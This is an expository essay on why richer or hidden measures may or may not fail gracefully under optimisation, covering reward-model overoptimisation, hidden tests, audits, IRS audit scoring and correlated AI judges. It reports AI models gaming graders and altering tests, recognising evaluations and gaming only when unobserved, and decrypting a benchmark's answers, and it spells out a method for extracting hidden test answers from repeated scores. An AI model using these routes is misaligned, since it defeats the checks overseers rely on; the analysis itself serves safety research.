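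These declines took hundreds of steps, so a developer with the better judge would have had time to stop, but one with only the training judge would have seen steady progress. Graceful degradation requires a decline to be visible as well as gradual, and these declines were not visible with the training judge alone. Gradual failure isn't limited to rich measures, since the simple verifier in Helff and colleagues' experiment also produced a gap that widened over time.

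Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfied one criterion earned a reward only some of the time. This slowed the gaming but didn't stop it. In science, the larger model's score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used, and the peak itself was no lower. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

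### More training and more capable models

A stronger optimiser can mean more training of the same model, a more capable model, or more time to think about each answer. These can have different effects, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The classic evidence on training pressure comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used one reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate those scores and optimised language models against the smaller models. The true score rose, peaked and then declined. They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the language model's original behaviour. When they picked the best-scoring of many answers, the gain in true score was roughly d(α − βd),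 where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. This gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation. But the true score peaked at about the same distance for both models, and the imitation's scores were too high by similar amounts. In that experiment, gaming increased with optimisation pressure but not with model size.

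Later comparisons of model size support this. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and the same weak judge. The share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, including the original, while the larger models scored better with the panel. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the weaker judge overrated larger models less. Late in medical training, its score exceeded the stronger judge's by 50 points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 47 for 4 billion and 40 for 8 billion.

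This is mildly reassuring, but all of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the judges they trained against were often at least as capable. The results also don't rule out a sudden change once a model becomes able to use a particular trick. Three of the experiments contain hints of such a threshold:

- The untuned judge in mathematics had an obvious weakness that the model in training never found.
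- A bonus for a rigid answer format spread more slowly in Wang and colleagues' experiment than the other planted weaknesses. When told to use the format, the model managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.
- In one model family, the check for sufficient features did almost no harm when the model started with a true score of 0.672. When extra preparation raised the starting score to 0.764, the harm increased from 0.017 to 0.087.

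The abrupt declines that Pan and colleagues saw in their simulations could have the same explanation, which is that a judge's weakness does no harm until a model can exploit it.

More time to think has a clearer effect, at least on the train task. Helff and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. It produced no lists at the lowest level, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the tasks, so the models seem to have turned to shortcuts mostly when an honest solution was difficult. A more capable model might therefore game some tasks less, because it can solve them, but game others that a weaker model would have failed.

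Comparisons between released models mostly suggest that newer and stronger models game their graders more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. Stronger models generally passed more often. But developers change a model's size, training and safeguards between releases, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability.

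Capability is also hard to measure independently of gaming. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Plotting gaming against capability requires a measure of capability that the model hasn't gamed, and such measures are hardest to find for the most capable models.

The grader's ability to recognise mistakes may also decline as the models it grades improve. In an exploratory part of his study, Zhang asked two strong AI judges to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the short tests. He measured how often each judge rated a correct program above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The two judges scored 89% and 79% on the small model's programs, but only 62% and 64% on programs they had written themselves. They did just as poorly on each other's programs, so the strong models' programs seem to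 have been harder to judge. The two sets of programs weren't matched, though, and Zhang draws no conclusion about other models.

In the experiments with AI judges and rubrics, the second score always came from a model that was larger than the one being trained, or at least better at judging. The researchers could recognise gaming because they had this more capable judge. None of these experiments tested the disputed case, in which the optimiser being trained is more capable than everyone and everything that checks it.

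None of these studies varied both the grader and the model's capability on the same task. The mathematics study compared rules with judges but trained models of only one size, and Mahmoud and colleagues varied the model's size but used only one judge. A direct test would train small and large models for equal lengths of time to write the company's database, with models of each size graded either by the twenty tests alone or by the tests and a reviewer's rubric. It would also need a reference that even the largest model couldn't fool, such as a database specification that a program can check completely.

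## Whether hiding part of the measure helps

The models in the rubric experiments never saw the criteria used to score them, yet they learned to exploit those criteria from their rewards alone. People have long hidden parts of a measure to prevent gaming. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test. Whether hiding them works depends on what the designers hide and how much an optimiser can learn by trial and error.

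### Four ways to hide something

Manheim lists secrecy, randomisation and criteria chosen afterwards among his strategies against gaming. A company that hires somebody to build a database could use them in four ways:

- *Hidden weights*: the contractor knows that speed and security both count, but not how much each one counts.
- *Hidden test items*: he has the specification, but not the tests.
- *Random audits*: he knows the rules, but not which parts of his work an engineer will examine closely.
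- *Criteria chosen afterwards*: the company settles some of the criteria or weights only once it has seen the work.

All four can reduce omission, because someone who knows that simultaneous writes might be tested has a reason to make them work. But they have to understand the goal without seeing the metric. Manheim warns that people who don't understand the goal will find the rewards arbitrary and lose motivation. He also warns that a company can use criteria chosen afterwards to justify a decision it has already made, so he would leave only part of the metric undecided, such as the weights.

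### A contractor who doesn't know which task will pay

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when hidden weights help. In terms of the database, their argument runs as follows:

1. The company wants both speed and security. The contractor finds one of these tasks easier, and only he knows which.
2. The company measures each result with some random error. A unit of effort on the harder task costs him λ times as much as a unit on the easier one, and his total cost is ½(easy effort + λ × hard effort)².
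3. If the company pays the same published rate for both results, he works only on the easier task, however small the difference between them.
4. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would make him willing to do both, but the company doesn't know which task that is. If it offers a choice of contracts, he can pick one that pays extra for the task he finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of contractor to work on both tasks.
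5. The company therefore announces that it will toss a coin. Heads pays mainly for speed, and tails mainly for security.
6. A contractor who works on only one task now risks earning very little. If he dislikes risk, he insures himself by doing some of each.

Suppose λ is 1.25, and the company pays 2.25 for each unit of the result that the coin selects and nothing for the other. If r is the contractor's aversion to risk and he works on both tasks, his efforts satisfy two equations:

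- easy effort + 1.25 × hard effort = 1
- easy effort − hard effort = ln(1.25)/(2.25r)

The second equation holds because extra money matters more to him when the coin goes against him. He moves effort to the harder task until money in that outcome is worth 1.25 times as much to him as in the better one, which offsets the task's extra difficulty.

| Aversion to risk (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task | Extra pay to make up for the coin toss |
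|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |

Among contractors who do some of both tasks, the one who dislikes risk most needs the least extra pay, because he takes the least risk.

Hidden weights beat published ones only if the contractor knows something about his costs that the company doesn't, he dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks, and the company's wish for balanced work is stronger than his preference for one task. If any of these conditions fails, some published contract does better, because the company has to pay him for bearing the risk of the coin toss. Even when all three hold, that payment can exceed what balanced work is worth to the company. Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss does better when the two tasks are almost equally costly, when the contractor is very averse to risk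 and the company measures precisely, or when the measurement errors are very small or almost identical for both tasks.

Their comparison covers only linear published rules. They acknowledge that a more complicated published rule could beat the coin toss, but set such rules aside as hard to describe and understand. That is a good reason when the optimiser is a person, but a weak one when the optimiser is far more capable than the people who write the rule.

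### An optimiser that doesn't mind risk

A contractor who is indifferent to risk treats the coin toss as if the company paid the average of the two rates. He ignores the harder task completely, as the last row of the table shows. Most AI training also pushes a model towards the highest average reward, so random weights should have roughly the same effect as their averages. When Yang and colleagues randomly left out rubric criteria during training, gaming slowed but didn't stop.

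Hidden weights also fail if the contractor can find out how the coin landed before he starts, because he then puts all his effort into the task that pays.

The scheme relies less on risk aversion if the company chooses the criteria afterwards. In this version, the company sees both results before it decides which pay rule to apply. It will choose the cheaper one, so if each rule pays for only one task, the contractor earns money only for his weaker result. If the company measures precisely, even a contractor who doesn't mind risk gains nothing by improving only his stronger result. But the company doesn't need secrecy for this, since it could publish a rule that pays for the weaker result. Requiring a program to pass every test, instead of adding up points, works in much the same way.

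Random audits also work without risk aversion if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a model in training can solve half of its tasks honestly but can fake a pass on all of them, and each pass earns a reward of 1. If engineers audit one task in ten and replace the reward for a fake with a penalty P, faking earns 0.9 − 0.1P per task on average. Honest work earns 0.5, so faking is worse when P is greater than 4. With one audit in a thousand, P would have to exceed 499.

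This calculation assumes that the engineers recognise every fake they examine. If they recognise only half, the penalty in the first case must exceed 9 instead of 4. If they recognise none, no penalty is enough. A random audit therefore helps against a far more capable optimiser only if the auditors can still tell good work from bad.

### How repeated scores use up a hidden test

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no items, and anyone who submits a set of answers gets back the exact number that are correct. An optimiser that understands none of the questions can recover every answer:

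1. It submits "yes" for all 1,000 items and notes the score.
2. It changes only the first answer to "no". If the score rises by one, the correct answer is "no". If the score falls by one, the correct answer is "yes".
3. It restores the first answer and repeats the step for each of the other items.

The attack takes 1,001 submissions, which a program might make within minutes. With a limit of five submissions a day, it would take about 200 days, or about two days for someone with 100 accounts.

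Rounding the score to a whole percentage would hide the effect of changing one answer, but the optimiser could still submit random sets of answers and reverse every answer in any set that scores below 50%. Each set would then be slightly better than chance on average, and taking the majority answer to each question across all the sets would be better still. On a test of 1,000 questions, the majority answers would be about 60% correct after 100 random submissions and about 69% correct after 400, though the optimiser would be no better at answering new questions.

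Training can use up a hidden test in the same way, since every reward reveals something about the measure behind it. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted bonuses in a judge as hidden weights, and the model found most of them. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* kept their value because the agents never received the results. Developers can also use up a test by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it, even though the model never sees a score.

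### What the reusable holdout and the Ladder guarantee

Statisticians have designed ways to answer many questions about hidden data without using it up so quickly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described one of them, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The participants have training data that they can study freely, while a program keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. When somebody asks how accurate a model is, the program does the following:

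1. It calculates the accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures are close, it returns the one from the training data, which reveals very little about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the comparison in the second step. Its answers are then very likely to stay close to the true accuracy on new data of the same kind, even if participants base each question on earlier answers.

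The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one hidden item can affect the answers. Replacing an item can change the probability of any series of answers by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn), B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of hidden items. With 100,000 items, noise of 0.02 and a budget of 50, ε is 0.05, so replacing one item can change the probability by at most about 5%. With 1,000 items and the same noise and budget, ε is 5 and the limit is a factor of about 148, which gives hardly any protection.

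The budget lasts a long time if participants rarely overfit, that is, rarely produce models that do much better on the training data than on new data. But an optimiser that keeps looking for ways to overfit will soon use it up. The reusable holdout then stops returning results to protect the hidden data, and the organiser has to collect new data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for competitions in which teams submit models and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. The method changes a team's score only when a new submission beats its previous best by a set margin. If the margin is one percentage point, changing a single answer out of 1,000 never changes the score, so a team using the first attack above learns nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard stays accurate even when teams adapt to their earlier scores. They also tested the method against practical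 attacks and on submissions from a real competition.

The guarantee covers only each team's best score, so a team learns little from a submission that doesn't beat its previous best. The guarantee also weakens when participants hold several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, keeping the error in the score below ε (not the privacy limit here) takes roughly M/ε³ hidden items, ignoring smaller factors. A participant with 100 accounts therefore means the organiser needs about 100 times as many items for the same accuracy, and halving the error takes eight times as many. This matters for AI agents because one operator can run thousands of copies.

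Both methods keep the score accurate for the kind of data in the test, but they do nothing about omission.

### A tax score kept secret since 1971

The IRS, the US tax authority, has combined a secret score with random audits for more than fifty years. *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, explains that computers score every individual tax return on how much an audit is likely to change the tax owed. Examiners review the returns with the highest scores and decide which ones to audit. Of about a million field audits of individual returns between 2014 and 2018, 45% came from this score.

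The general method is public, though the variables and weights are not. Hiniker, in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, described it in 1987:

1. The IRS audits a random sample of returns in depth.
2. It separates returns that needed a large tax increase from those that needed little or no change.
3. For each line on the form, it compares how often the two groups reported amounts in a given range. In Hiniker's invented example, 20% of the first group and 8% of the second reported between $201 and $225, a ratio of 2.5.
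4. It multiplies each ratio by a weight that allows for overlap between the lines. With a weight of 2, an amount in this range adds 5 points to the score, while an amount above $450 adds only 0.4.
5. It adds up the points from about 10 to 15 lines.

At the time, the IRS repeated the random audits every three years and used the results to update the formulas. Random audits can reveal what people are hiding in returns with low scores, which the IRS would never discover if it learned only from returns with high ones. They still made up about 9% of field audits between 2014 and 2018.

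But updates haven't always been frequent. According to the IRS, a related score for unreported income was first based on tax returns for 1974 and next updated with returns for 1985. Examiners also miss a lot in the random audits. The US Government Accountability Office reports that the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting for 2014 to 2016 rose from $145 billion to $278 billion a year after adjusting for what examiners failed to detect. A score built on these audits can reflect only the kinds of evasion that examiners can find.

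It is also unclear how well the score selects returns. In 2019 TIGTA found that in most classes of return, those with the highest scores didn't bring in more tax than those with lower scores. The IRS disputed the analysis. These figures also don't show how much evasion the secrecy prevents, because no published score exists for comparison.

Taxpayers have far fewer chances to work out the score than an AI model in training would. Most of them file one return a year and learn only whether the IRS audits it. *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026) gives an audit rate of 0.3% for the 2021 tax year. At that rate, an accountant with 10,000 clients would see about 30 audits, some of them unrelated to the score. A model in training may receive thousands of rewards in an hour, so how long the tax score has lasted is only weak evidence of how long a hidden reward would last.

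### Models that recognise tests

A hidden test can also fail, even if its answers stay secret, when an optimiser can tell it apart from ordinary work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random piece of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

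Models also suggest, without being asked, that they may be being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the conversations in which an automated system tested its behaviour. In 2026 it reported that on two of the 1,266 problems in BrowseComp, a public test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, worked out which one it was, and then found and decrypted the answers. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how fast the ability is growing.

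Even imperfect recognition of tests could have serious consequences. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests, and games the metric only when it thinks nobody is testing it. It would game the metric in 10% of tests and 90% of real jobs, so the test results would make it look far more reliable than it is.

Random audits of real work avoid this problem. If the company waits until the agent has finished its jobs before choosing which ones to examine, the agent can't tell which those will be while it works. The audits still depend on records that the agent can't alter and on engineers who can recognise gaming.

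Hiding the criteria can also give a capable optimiser a reason to target the people or systems that hold them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents that were unsure how they would be scored put great effort into finding out.

### What outsiders lose

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find faults in a measure. A tax lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *IRS Uses Secret Computer Scores To Select Tax Returns for Auditing* (2011) called the process behind the audit score "highly secretive within the service". By 2020, according to TIGTA, only a limited number of staff could see the details of how the IRS developed the score. The IRS had last updated the main documents on that process in 2014, and had gone about 13 years between evaluations of alternative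 methods. Outsiders could find and report the faults in Lean's kernel, which is public.

TIGTA also found that a simple criterion could pick out profitable audits. It looked at 1,142 audited returns that reported no business income and business losses of at least $100,000. These audits brought in an average of $53,183 each, more than the average for seven of the ten strategies the IRS used to select returns. But if the IRS published this criterion as a fixed rule, people could avoid it by reporting a loss of $99,999 or one dollar of income.

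Unfairness is harder to notice when the rules are secret. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* examined another IRS program, which selects returns that claim certain tax credits. Some of the program's risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS hadn't updated them since 2001. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used confidential tax records to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Outsiders without those records couldn't have made the estimate.

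The IRS now also uses AI to select returns. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that the agency keeps the selection criteria secret so that people who break the rules can't use them to avoid detection. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that TIGTA examined five of these uses of AI and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests. Staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data, but without records even an inspector with access can't confirm this.

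Manheim points out that managers may leak secret criteria if their own performance depends on the results, or if the people they measure persuade them to. He recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as examiners do when they write new questions each year.

Examiners can also publish old questions once they no longer need to be secret, so outsiders can look for faults. The company could do the same with its hidden database tests. But it would need new tests for every round, and outsiders would find a fault only after the company had relied on the result. A capable agent could also study the published tests to predict the next ones.

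## Whether several independent measures fail more gradually

A company that can't keep its tests secret for long can still judge the same work in several ways and hope that no single trick works against all of them. Much of the claim that richer measures fail gradually depends on this hope. Whether it is justified depends much more on what causes each measure's errors than on the number of measures.

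### Where the errors come from

Two measures are independent if a bad program that fools one of them is no more likely than any other bad program to fool the other. This requires their mistakes to have different causes. The company could add to its twenty database tests in three ways:

- *More criteria for the same judge*: an engineer scores the database on ten points instead of one. This reduces omission, but if she misunderstands how the program stores records, she may get all ten wrong.
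- *More judges with a similar background*: the company asks three engineers who trained together, or three AI models that learned from much the same text. They can correct each other's slips, but not mistakes that come from what they were all taught.
- *Evidence from outside*: the company cuts the power halfway through a write and counts the damaged records, or counts customers' complaints over six months.

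Outside evidence can also mislead. The company might cut the power at a harmless moment, or customers might not notice that a record is wrong. But these faults have little to do with what an engineer finds convincing, so a program usually won't benefit from them just because it exploits her blind spots.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose each of three checks wrongly passes one bad program in a thousand. If the checks are independent, only one bad program in a billion passes all three. A contractor who submits one bad program will almost certainly have it rejected, but an optimiser that tries a trillion will find about a thousand that pass.

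A fourth independent check would reduce that number to about one, and a fifth would leave roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that any passed. Each additional check makes a blind search a thousand times longer, which is a strong reason to use several.

A capable optimiser can work on one check at a time if it learns each check's verdict separately and can combine the tricks it finds in a single program. If each trick takes about a thousand attempts to find, passing all three checks takes about 3,000 attempts instead of a billion. The company can make this harder by reporting only whether a program passed every check.

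The one-in-a-billion figure applies to bad programs chosen without regard to the checks. A sufficiently capable optimiser can get past all three checks if some bad program passes them all and the optimiser can find it. Two proof checkers would hardly ever fail on the same proof by chance, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two by combining unrelated faults.

### Judges that share mistakes

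AI judges are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Researchers often summarise such results as an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). J is the actual number, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Kohli's judges had a correlation of 0.39, so nine of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges like these could never raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

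Other panels have given similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found that 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single judge in it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

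The effective number can also make a panel look much safer than it is. Suppose the company's three checks still pass one bad program in a thousand each, but one bad program in 100,000 has a feature that fools all three. The correlation between any two checks is only about 0.01, and the effective number is 2.94 out of 3. But the chance that all three fail together rises from one in a billion to about one in 100,000. An optimiser that tried a trillion bad programs would find about ten million that pass all three.

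In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found a milder version of this problem among 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, estimates based on correlations between pairs of models understated how often every model got the same question wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model almost always had the right answer.

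Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a search can exploit judges' errors when a company averages their scores. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of K candidates and the errors have light tails, the winner's score is too high by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This bound excludes any error that is the same for every candidate.

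The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and is only 2.8 times as large for a trillion as for 32. Using five independent judges instead of one reduces it by 55%. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, five judges reduce it by only 28%, and no number of judges could reduce it by more than 38%. The bound doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors.

### Averages, minimums and majorities

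The company also needs a rule for combining its scores. Suppose it rates programs from 0 to 100 for speed and for security. One program gets 100 for speed and 0 for security, and another gets 45 for both. Averaging the two scores ranks the first program higher, 50 to 45, but taking the lower score ranks the second higher, 45 to 0.

An average, like a sum, lets a very high score make up for a very low one. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it ignores everything above the lowest score, so a program with 45 and 45 beats one with 44 and 100. The scores must also be on comparable scales, or a judge who never gives more than 50 will decide almost every case.

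If both scores come from judges rating the same quality, it is less clear which program to choose. Taking the minimum means treating the 100 as a mistake, but the mistake could be the 0.

For pass/fail verdicts, requiring every judge to agree is the equivalent of a minimum. The table assumes three independent judges, each of whom passes one bad program in a thousand and rejects 5% of good ones:

| Rule | Bad programs that pass | Good programs rejected |
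|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| At least two of three must pass it | about 3 in a million | 0.7% |
| All three must pass it | 1 in a billion | 14% |

Requiring all ten judges to approve a program would reject 40% of good ones. A majority vote among three judges rejects far fewer good programs and still stops most bad ones, but an optimiser has to fool only two of the three. Neither rule helps against an optimiser that exploits a weakness all the judges share.

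Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the insecure program's scores of 1 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the penalty is half the variance, its total is 0.375, which is less than the balanced program's 0.45. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement, but if it were less than one fifth of the variance, the insecure program would win again.

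### Experiments with several reward models

Two groups tested these rules on reward models, which predict people's ratings, in 2023. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They optimised a language model against the five together and used a larger reward model in place of human raters. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, because human raters often disagree on about that proportion.

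When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the larger model's score never declined under the minimum or the penalty for disagreement, but it declined under the average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty both reduced the decline but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to stop it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

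Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on real human ratings in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results. They built some panels from five copies of one pretrained model, each tuned on the ratings with a different random seed. They built others from five models that had each gone separately through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

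When a panel of separately pretrained reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, its choices beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a panel with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. In these tests, averaging the panel's scores usually did as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum generally did worse.

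But every panel kept some faults that all its members shared:

- The share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only 8% of the answers in the human ratings had that form.
- Summaries became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original text.
- When factual accuracy was the target, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that says less contains fewer errors.

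Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation produced answers very unlike any that had been rated, and that all the reward models made the same error in scoring them. This limits what disagreement between the models can reveal. Both groups used models that are small by current standards, but the same problem has appeared in more recent experiments.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Its reward was the probability that a judge would answer yes to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started repeating its final answer and writing that it was the only logical conclusion.

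With a panel of four judges from different families, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The rule for combining the scores was already fairly strict, because it averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities. If three judges gave 0.9 and the fourth gave 0.01, the reward was the same as if all four had given 0.29. The model still raised its reward by finding empty phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

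A shared mistake can also spread to cases that no judge saw. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. When a grader accepted wrong answers in no particular pattern, the model memorised them for individual questions, and almost nothing carried over to new ones. But when strict AI judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, the models learned to avoid the whole category.

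A majority vote of five judges gave no protection. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states, and the two models trained on its verdicts then refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals in that category that they had known before. The models lost good answers rather than gaming the judges, but the result illustrates why the pattern of errors matters, since a model learns a rule from systematic mistakes, while a random mistake affects only one answer.

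Afrin and Shihab also compared a panel of five judges with single judges on 120 mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. The panel chose a correct answer about 2.8 percentage points more often and overrated its choices less. Taking the average of the judges' scores, taking the minimum and using more elaborate weightings all worked about equally well. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so the study can't show which rule is best.

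### Measures kept as alarms

The company can use a second measure as a target that affects which programs or models score best, or use it only as an alarm to warn people when something is wrong. An alarm stays useful longer because the optimiser isn't rewarded for satisfying it. Rentschler and Roberts point out that stopping training when accuracy on separate problems began to fall would have avoided the collapse, although the judge's weakness would have remained.

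A company can turn an alarm into a target without meaning to. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of models that game their grader, and every training run produces such a model. If the company retrains whenever the alarm goes off and keeps the first model that passes, it will need about ten runs on average and will always end up with a model that games the grader undetected. To avoid this, engineers have to find and fix the fault in the grader before they train again.

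A measure used to detect gaming also needs to make different errors from the measures being optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against small reward models, then checked the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human ratings and a general language model that wasn't. The general model detected more gaming. The larger reward model was more accurate than the small ones on ordinary answers, but it shared some of their mistakes.

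Disagreement among judges can warn of some errors without outside evidence, but Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges have independent errors with a variance of 1. Their disagreement averages 0.8, and the average of their scores has an error variance of 0.2. If 0.9 of each judge's variance is instead shared, their disagreement falls to 0.08, while the error variance of the average rises to 0.92. The judges agree much more, even though their average score is much less reliable. The scores alone can't distinguish a shared error from real quality, so the company needs some evidence from outside the panel.

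Sometimes it is better to use that evidence in the target. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer in 10% of its evaluations, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This resembles the random audits described earlier, and it worked because the evidence was exact. A measure with no exploitable faults doesn't have to be held back as an alarm. The company has no measure that reliable for its database, and it can't wait six months for complaints about every version the agent tries.

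### The shape of the decline

To test for graceful degradation, researchers would need to plot true value against optimisation pressure for both a simple measure and a richer one. Under the richer measure, true value should fall slowly compared with how often people check, and something they can observe should fall with it. True value also should not drop suddenly just beyond the tested pressures.

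Some measured declines have been smooth. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve described earlier, d(α − βd), as n increased. Here d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. They had chosen the formula for the curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Suppose the true score peaks at 1,000 answers. If the formula held indefinitely, half the gain would be gone at about 80 million answers and all of it at about 50 billion. This decline is gradual even with a single reward model, so a smooth decline doesn't require several measures. The formula applies only to more search by the same model, not to search by a more capable one.

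In some settings, developers may be able to estimate when further optimisation stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit for an idealised case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learned from M comparisons and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given question, the true gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however hard anyone optimises.

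With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1%, the limit is about 4.2σ, and ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.7σ. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the gain grew with the amount of data in roughly this way. The limit is a reason for developers to stop early, but they can't use it to predict how steeply true value falls if they continue.

Other declines have come with little warning. Pan and colleagues' flawed metrics mostly had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, but four of them still led to a sudden drop once the model was large enough. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models learned to solve programming problems in an environment where they could alter the tests. They tried and failed to alter them in the first ten training steps, then solved problems honestly until about step 25. A developer who checked at step 20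 would have concluded that the problem had gone away. The models then went back to altering the tests with a method that worked, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds.

A low rate of gaming at the start is also weak reassurance. *SimHack* (2026) reports that this rate doesn't determine when gaming will increase sharply, because a model that rarely games at first may discover a trick during training and quickly come to rely on it.

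In the experiments with several reward models, panels often delayed the decline or made it smaller, especially when their members had different pretraining. But Rentschler and Roberts's panel had the same late collapse as a single judge, so the experiments don't establish that panels fail gradually. None of these studies tested simple and richer measures against optimisers with a wide range of capabilities. A delay is useful if people use the extra time to look for faults, but it can also make them more confident in a measure that is about to fail.

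### Whether people would notice in time

Even a gradual decline can be hard to detect. Suppose 90% of the agent's databases are sound, and the share falls to 85% after an upgrade. If engineers carefully examine 100 databases from before the upgrade and 100 from after it, a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the fall only about one time in five. To detect it four times out of five, they would need to examine about 680 from each period. A sudden collapse would be obvious from a much smaller sample, but it might already have caused damage by the time engineers noticed it.

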